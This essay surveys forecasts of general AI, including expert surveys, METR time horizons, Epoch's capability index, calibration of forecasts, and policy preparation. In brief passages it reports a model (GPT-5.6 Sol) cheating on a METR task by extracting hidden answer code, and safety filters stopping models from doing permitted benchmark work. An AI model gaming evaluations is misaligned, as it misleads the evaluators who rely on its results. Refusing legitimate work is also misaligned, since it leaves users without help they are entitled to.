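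A single language model can now sit exams, write software and play unfamiliar games. By Alexander's count, ChatGPT met five of the survey milestones at once. This suggests that the dates when machines reach different milestones have become more correlated, at least for work that can be done through text, though we can't tell from a few such cases how strong the correlation is.

Many tasks may depend on more than better language models. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluate AI on tasks from their own occupations, started with 18,786 tasks from a database of American jobs and used the language model GPT-4 to pick out those where such a model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-4 picked 62.6%, leaving out, for example, tasks that are mainly physical. GPT-4 is an old model, and saving a tenth of the time is much less than doing the whole task without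 a human. But if even a fifth of tasks depend on better robots, improving language models alone won't enable machines to do them all.

### Every task in 45 years, every job in 122

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years. A smaller group was asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 122 years.

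These answers are the wrong way round. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. Both questions were about what would be feasible, so the difference can't be because employers would be slow to buy the machines.

The same thing has happened in every round of the survey since. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the round that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026:

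| Round | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every job | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and jobs is now smaller in years but larger in proportion. The date for jobs was 2.7 times as far away as the date for tasks in 2016 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024.

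Last-task arithmetic can't explain this by itself, because the list of all tasks includes everything that people do in their jobs, so its last item can't fall before the last job does. But the arithmetic may help to explain what the respondents were thinking about. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the question about all jobs came at the end of a series on particular occupations. Respondents had already given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and for an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just considered that occupation, they gave a similar date for all jobs, with a median of 90 years compared with 100 for the occupation.

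People who went straight to the question about every task gave a median answer of 40 years, which is earlier than the 50 years the other group gave for the work of AI researchers alone. They seem not to have gone through the hardest tasks one by one, and may have imagined one invention that could do everything.

The competing explanation is that respondents have no settled view and react to the wording, as they did when asked about a top-forty song. When asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task, they gave a median answer of 40 years, but when asked how likely this was within 40 years, they gave a median answer of 30%. For the next twenty years, the group asked about every task gave a median chance of 10%, while the group asked about every job gave 0.01%.

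*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the gap to wording. But for the question about tasks, it quotes a looser definition from a pre-2016 survey, which required machines to do only "most human professions" as well as a typical person. This makes the answers look more consistent than they were.

A 2019 survey also suggests that respondents don't think much about the last task. Zhang and colleagues asked about almost all tasks rather than all of them, which should lead to earlier forecasts if a few hard tasks are delaying the date. In the example with ten independent tasks, the probability that machines beat humans at nine or more is 1.1%, eleven times the probability that they do so at all ten. Yet the forecasts did not differ significantly from those of 2016. Perhaps the respondents expected machines to beat humans at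 all the tasks at about the same time, or perhaps they paid little attention to the definition.

The two explanations overlap, since a series of questions can affect the answers by making people think about the last job. A survey could test this by asking some people about all jobs without asking them about particular occupations. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest round don't know why the gap is so large. Until the cause is known, anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date should also quote 2098.

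### If lost tasks stay lost

Humans have rarely, if ever, won back a fixed task that machines dominated. If this continues, the list of dominated tasks can only grow. People who expect general AI in 2030 or in 2100 then agree about the direction, but disagree about the order in which machines will overtake humans at tasks and how fast.

Because people don't win tasks back, a long list gets easier to complete as machines win each task. Suppose machines already beat humans at six of the ten tasks and have an independent 50% chance of winning each of the other four. Their chance of completing the list is now 6%, up from 0.1% when all ten remained. If people could win tasks back, machines would also have to stay ahead on the first six while they worked on the rest.

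The list of tasks at which machines beat humans can keep growing without ever covering all tasks. If machines start with 40% of tasks and every decade close half of the remaining distance to 80%, their share will always rise but never reach 80%. People also invent new work. If machines beat humans at 50 of 100 tasks today and 60 of 150 in ten years, they have gained ten tasks, but their share has fallen from 50% to 40%. Also, the evidence that machines keep their lead at a task once they have gained it comes mainly from games.

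A forecaster needs another argument to conclude that machines will eventually do everything. Erdil argues, for example, that the human brain is proof that some machine can do any mental task, but a forecaster can't derive a date from that argument.

### What the current dates refer to

The best-known forecasts of general AI range from 2028 to the end of the century, but they are forecasts of different events.

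The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Engineers might still be better than AI at some parts of the work at that point, so a single task that AI does badly would delay the milestone only if the company couldn't work without it.

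Two Metaculus questions about general AI each require a single system to pass four tests. For "weakly general" AI, the tests are a conversation in which the system passes for a person, Winograd questions, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question about the "first general AI system" has harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car. Both forecasts depend on when the last task on a very short list is achieved, though, as with Angry Birds, companies may see little reason to try these tasks.

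The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a much longer list, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
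| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every job | 2098 |

These dates differ partly because the forecasts define general AI differently. The earliest dates are for AI that can do one kind of work or pass four tests, and the model car task probably accounts for some of the four years between the two Metaculus dates.

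The institute's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, even though the experts' definition leaves out physical work. They may have taken the comparison with strong professionals seriously, or they may expect slower progress. The year 2050 also overstates their confidence, because it is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median chance of that was 80%. If we treat the medians as the views of one person, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

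The AI Impacts dates are the oldest in the table. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to that survey round responded, and its authors think it probably included too few people from the leading AI companies.

Some forecasts have changed since October 2026. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, had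 given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A forecast of when machines will beat humans at AI research matters for forecasts of general AI because AI research may be the one task whose automation would speed up the automation of all the others. It is not itself a forecast of general AI by the broader definitions, since a superhuman AI researcher would not be able to repair a boiler. The respondents in 2016 did not seem to expect the other tasks to follow quickly, as their median dates for automating AI researchers' work and for automating all jobs were forty years apart.

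### Disagreement that definitions can't explain

People disagree widely about how difficult it will be for machines to do every task. In a 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until machines could do so, while those who had studied in North America gave 74 years.

A more recent paper, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compares survey answers from American adults and the staff of Anthropic, where the research took place. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The answers about work are not fully comparable, because many Anthropic employees write software and most Americans don't. In both groups, people who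 expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups disagreed mainly about what AI would be able to do. Anthropic's staff know more about its systems than the public does, but they also have a stake in its success.

Forecasters can also disagree with their own earlier views. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he now thought it would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change saves

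log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6 months

His new requirement reflected how impressed he was by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a precise definition of an automated coder, but by August they still did not know how difficult that milestone was. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they considered it unclear which time horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does.

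### Would there be a clear warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that we should not expect an unmistakable sign shortly before general AI arrives.

Yudkowsky started from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Smoke is evidence of a fire, but people look at those around them before they react. A fire alarm gets them moving because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky thought that no event would act as a fire alarm for general AI.

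Yudkowsky also argued that researchers judge how far away an achievement is by how hard it would be with their current tools, so it can seem remote until shortly before someone succeeds. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd questions. Language models passed 90% in 2019, about when the two years ran out.

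People have also been wrong about which tasks would be a sign of general AI. Hofstadter thought a program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue showed that a program could excel at chess without it. After several such mistakes, people have good reason to doubt that a machine's success at the next famous task is a sign of general AI, even if one day it is.

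Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, replied in 2021 that fire alarms are the wrong model, because people often respond to a danger as evidence and arguments build up, without any single signal. The surveys give her some support. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which time ChatGPT was released, the forecast date for machines beating humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Many people also changed their forecasts after METR's estimate in 2026. But thezvi asks why they needed that estimate when Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying the same about their own progress. This is close to Yudkowsky's point, since the evidence was available before many people reacted. Those who did react still disagree about 2027.

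How much warning we get also depends on how closely the tasks are connected. In the example with ten independent tasks, machines beat humans at the first after about a year and at the last after about 39, which leaves decades to notice the trend. If machines beat humans at all ten at once, we get no such warning. General-purpose models make this more likely for computer work than for plumbing.

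## How do forecasters deal with a difficulty they cannot know?

Students choosing a profession and governments writing laws have to act before anyone knows how hard a task will be for machines. To help them, forecasters need to estimate the difficulty from something they can observe, such as how long it took machines to beat humans at a similar task or how many attempts have already failed.

### Timing the climb from beginner to champion

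One approach is to wait until programs reach the level of a human beginner, and then assume that they will need as long to pass the best human as they did at some other task. AI Impacts puts that time at about 49 years for chess. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987, though the early records are poor. She counts them as superhuman from 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers the labelling of photographs:

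| Task | From first program to beginner | From beginner to best human |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 0 years | About 49 years |
| Go | Less than 19 years | More than 30 years |
| Labelling photographs | More than 14 years | 3 years |

Suppose a forecaster in 2006 had just learned that chess took 49 years and assumed Go would take as long. Counting from 1987, the forecaster would have predicted 2036, which is 19 years too late. In 2012 a program first labelled photographs better than an untrained person. Adding 49 years gives 2061 for beating a trained person, but a program did that in 2015.

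Programs went from beginner level to the best human level faster at labelling photographs than at chess, partly because people differ less at labelling. The five untrained people whom AI Impacts tested got a median of 81% right, and the trained person got 94.9%. On the Elo scale, with the benchmark as the opponent, that gap is about 256 points, compared with 2082 points between a beginner and the best human at chess. Programs therefore had about an eighth as far to go, and they covered the distance about twice as fast. The comparison is rough because nobody competes at labelling photographs. The trained person was the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred of them, and a champion might have set a much higher standard.

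Levy made his 1986 chess forecast by extending a graph of the programs' ratings, so he didn't need to base it on how long another task had taken. Forecasters can only extend a graph like this if people and programs are scored on the same scale, as they are in chess but not in law or plumbing.

### Counting failures

A forecaster without such a scale can still count failed attempts. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. If s out of n attempts have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is

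P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updating on the results. By early 2015, programs had lost all eleven yearly Arimaa challenges. The rule gives the next program a 1/13 chance of winning, or about 8%, and that program won.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts after n failures is m / (n + m + 1), which gives 29% for the next five challenges together. Such forecasts are reasonable for something that happened once in twelve years. But the rule's forecast for a single year fell from 33% for 2005 to 8% for 2015, so a forecaster who used it would have grown more confident in the humans every year while the programs were getting stronger. The rule can't account for that improvement because it assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success.

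Ratings would have helped forecasters. To win the prize, a program had to win two games out of three against each of three defenders. A program 218 Elo points behind each defender, as in the matches from 2009 to 2014, had about a 0.2% chance of doing so. Sharp gained 315 points on the Arimaa website before the 2015 match, which would raise the chance to 34%. Its programmer estimated the gain at about 400 points, which would raise the chance to 58%. These figures assume that the ratings were exact, which they weren't. Still, a forecaster who knew how fast Sharp was improving had good reason to put its chance at several times the figure from Laplace's rule.

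Long histories make the problem worse. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968. If we count each year from then through 2015 as a failure, Laplace's rule gives a 2% chance for 2016, although AlphaGo had already beaten a professional by then. The rule is most useful to people who would otherwise say "never", because it doesn't give a chance of zero however many attempts have failed.

### Putting many tasks on one scale

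A single task provides few data points, and a program may go from hopeless to superhuman between two of them. Progress looks smoother when researchers combine many tasks, and AI forecasting now relies heavily on two general measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced one of them, METR's time horizon.

METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. If nobody completes a task, a researcher estimates the time instead. Then each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

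P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model for exam questions, but METR replaces the unknown difficulty with the logarithm of human working time, which it can measure.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

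horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is about a tenth. It was also about a tenth for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026), in a post on how its modelling choices affect the results, gives the model's 50% horizon as 11 hours and 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was a little over an hour. An employer who can accept one failure in five, but not one in two, would have to give it much shorter tasks.

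*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The growth is roughly exponential, so forecasters describe it by its doubling time. METR (2026) estimated in January that the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

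To see what a forecaster can get from this, take a task that needs a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. From a horizon of 12 hours, reaching it takes

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. These are the dates for a one-month horizon if we start from Opus 4.6's release:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
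|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | April 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | June 2026 | October 2026 |

The dates span more than two years, even with continued exponential growth assumed in every row. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by about ten months at the faster pace, if the 80% horizon starts at a tenth of the 50% horizon. Still, a range of a few years is far narrower than the century that separated the calculations for Go.

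The other measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which doesn't need human working times. Epoch collects the scores of many models on many benchmarks and fits a curve of this form to all of them together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken a harder one, Epoch can use B's results to compare A with C. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that GPT-5 scores 150 and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 130.

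Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Starting from GPT-5's score in August 2025, thirteen months at that pace gives about 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 167, according to Epoch's page on the model. The match slightly overstates how well the trend predicts scores, because the 15-point estimate used data up to December 2025, which covers some of those thirteen months.

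### From the general trend to a particular task

A forecaster who had predicted Astra's ECI score correctly would still not have known which benchmarks it would master, because that depends on the gap between its capability (C) and each benchmark's difficulty (D). The trend gives an estimate of C, but Epoch can estimate D only from the scores of models that have already tried the benchmark. If they all score zero, D is high, but nobody can tell how high.

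Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before either measure existed. Someone looking at a graph of speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but they could not have learned from it that programs would start to improve quickly at reading comprehension after 2016.

METR's measure should do better here, because anyone can time a person at a task before a machine has succeeded at it. But human time predicts a machine's success only on average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it could do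 and tasks it couldn't, and a forecaster can't tell from a task's length which kind it is.

Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, sometimes with only rough estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure differently, took about 20 months to double. The length of a video hardly affected whether a model answered questions about it correctly, and the pay for a freelance programming job hardly affected whether a model succeeded at it. METR warns against calculating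 horizons from such measures.

Machines can therefore still fail at short tasks after they have mastered long ones. The everyday computer tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark described by Epoch AI, take people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded at about 73% of them, and the best systems of the time at a little over 40%. An employer who had relied on the horizon for software would have been surprised by how often those systems failed. By the end of 2025, the best score had reached 72.6%, nearly the same as people's.

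Law and finance may be in a similar position now. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, on which the best model scored 12%. According to a Turkish report on the results, Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law and all but one scored zero in finance. In finance, a model had to find the information it needed among thousands of files. Some of the low scores in other fields came from safety filters that stopped models from doing the work. As in the early years of Arimaa, a score of zero doesn't show how far away success is.

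Critics say the time horizon also exaggerates what AI can do at work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other people or programs, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR has acknowledged these limits of its tasks. It also says its timings fit a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and that someone familiar with it would often be faster.

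Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. It reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would suggest. This is better evidence about work than any benchmark, but it covers only a few months. Staff may also hand over messier tasks as the models improve, which would slow the horizon's measured growth.

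### Reaching the end of the scale

METR designed its measure to outlast individual benchmarks, but in 2026 its tasks became too easy for the models. It had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of these under timed conditions, so the lengths of the rest were estimates. METR found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. For a task listed at ten hours, that range is two and a half to forty hours.

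With so few hard tasks to fail, a model's horizon depends heavily on details of the calculation. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, which kept it above 50% for longer. Without them, a steeper curve fitted best. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

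In a progress report for February, METR (2026) called the enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated. In May, it added a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 with five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly.

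METR published new measurements on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI tests for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But some abilities were still growing exponentially, most clearly where a computer can check the answer.

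A trend can also change. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and dated the apparent doubling of the company's pace to around October 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Part of the evidence was the scores of unreleased Anthropic models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. Even with a perfect method of extrapolation, most forecasters would have had incomplete data.

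### Giving a range and checking it

Forecasters can admit how little they know by giving a range instead of a date. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as whether people could buy a robot to do their laundry (Carlini, 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). When the answer was a number, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain it.

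Carlini could show, before anyone knew the answers, that many of these ranges were too narrow. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that no possible answer was in more than half of the readers' ranges, so at least half of the readers were bound to be wrong.

Most of a well-calibrated group's 90% ranges could occasionally miss the answer to a question, because everyone might overlook the same thing. But if the ranges are right nine times out of ten on average, this can happen on at most one question in five. Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected general AI soon and among those who thought language models would never be useful.

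Anyone could have been certain of being right by answering "0 to 100%", but such a forecast is useless. A scoring rule for ranges therefore has to reward narrow ones as well as correct ones. One common rule for 90% ranges, where lower scores are better, is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome misses it

If the outcome is 97%, a range of 60–80% scores 20 + 20 × 17 = 360, a range of 0–100% scores 100, and a range of 50–98% scores 48. A forecaster does best under this rule by giving a range that reflects their actual uncertainty.

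Combining forecasts from people who disagree is an easy way to widen ranges. If half of a group is sure of 50–70% and the other half of 80–95%, the combined range has to cover both. This may help explain why the experts surveyed in 2016, whose answers Grace and colleagues averaged, did well on this measure. Alexander found that by 2023 only one outcome, machines' failure to beat human players at Angry Birds, had fallen outside their 90% ranges. But averaging doesn't widen a range when people agree, and it can't correct a mistake they all share. The 2022 panel was confidently wrong about nearly all the milestones that machines soon reached.

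Measuring calibration also takes many settled questions. The 2025 survey whose benchmark forecasts were mostly close also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for computer security, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much about calibration. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

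The survey also shows that short-term accuracy may tell us little about long-term forecasts. People who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. So we can't use their results for 2025 to decide whose date for general AI to trust.

Individual forecasters can still learn which way they tend to err. Planned Obsolescence's author scored her own answers to the same survey and found that she had slightly overestimated AI's benchmark performance and greatly underestimated its revenue. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view that AI does well on tests early and becomes useful in practice late.

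### Preparing instead of predicting

Narayanan thinks people put too much effort into predicting breakthroughs. In AI as Normal Technology, he argues that they want predictions because they assume a new ability will change society at once, whereas even important inventions spread slowly. Electric power took about forty years to replace steam in factories. Companies tested self-driving cars for many years, and he thinks there was little reason to doubt that the cars would eventually work. Governments could have used that time to plan how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs. Instead, some people are now calling for bans on self-driving cars that are already on the road.

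On this view, a government can prepare for self-driving cars without predicting the year they will arrive. It can wait until machines drive well in one city and still have years before they drive everywhere. This approach is especially suited to dealing with effects on jobs. Radiologists, for example, have had a decade to get used to programs that read scans, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

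The argument is much weaker for abilities that can do harm before many people use them, such as finding flaws in software. A single group with a program that finds serious flaws could attack computers all over the world, even if no ordinary company had adopted the program. Slow adoption would then make things worse, because every organisation that uses the faulty software has to install a repair, and many take a long time to do so.

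OpenAI's own ratings show how quickly such an ability can develop. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" ability in computer security, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The two announcements were less than seven months apart, whereas the change in factory power that Narayanan uses as an example took forty years.

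Companies can create some of the delay that Narayanan relies on. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full security abilities, and the public version refuses advanced security requests. These limits give defenders time to find flaws first, but only until someone else releases an equally capable model without them.

Developers can also decide in advance what they will do once a model reaches a certain level of ability, whenever that happens. They then need to measure abilities instead of predicting them, which is easier but can still be hard. Rodriguez describes a threshold that Anthropic will reach when its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold.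 After METR's study, a METR staff member concluded that Anthropic had already passed it, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either conclusion.
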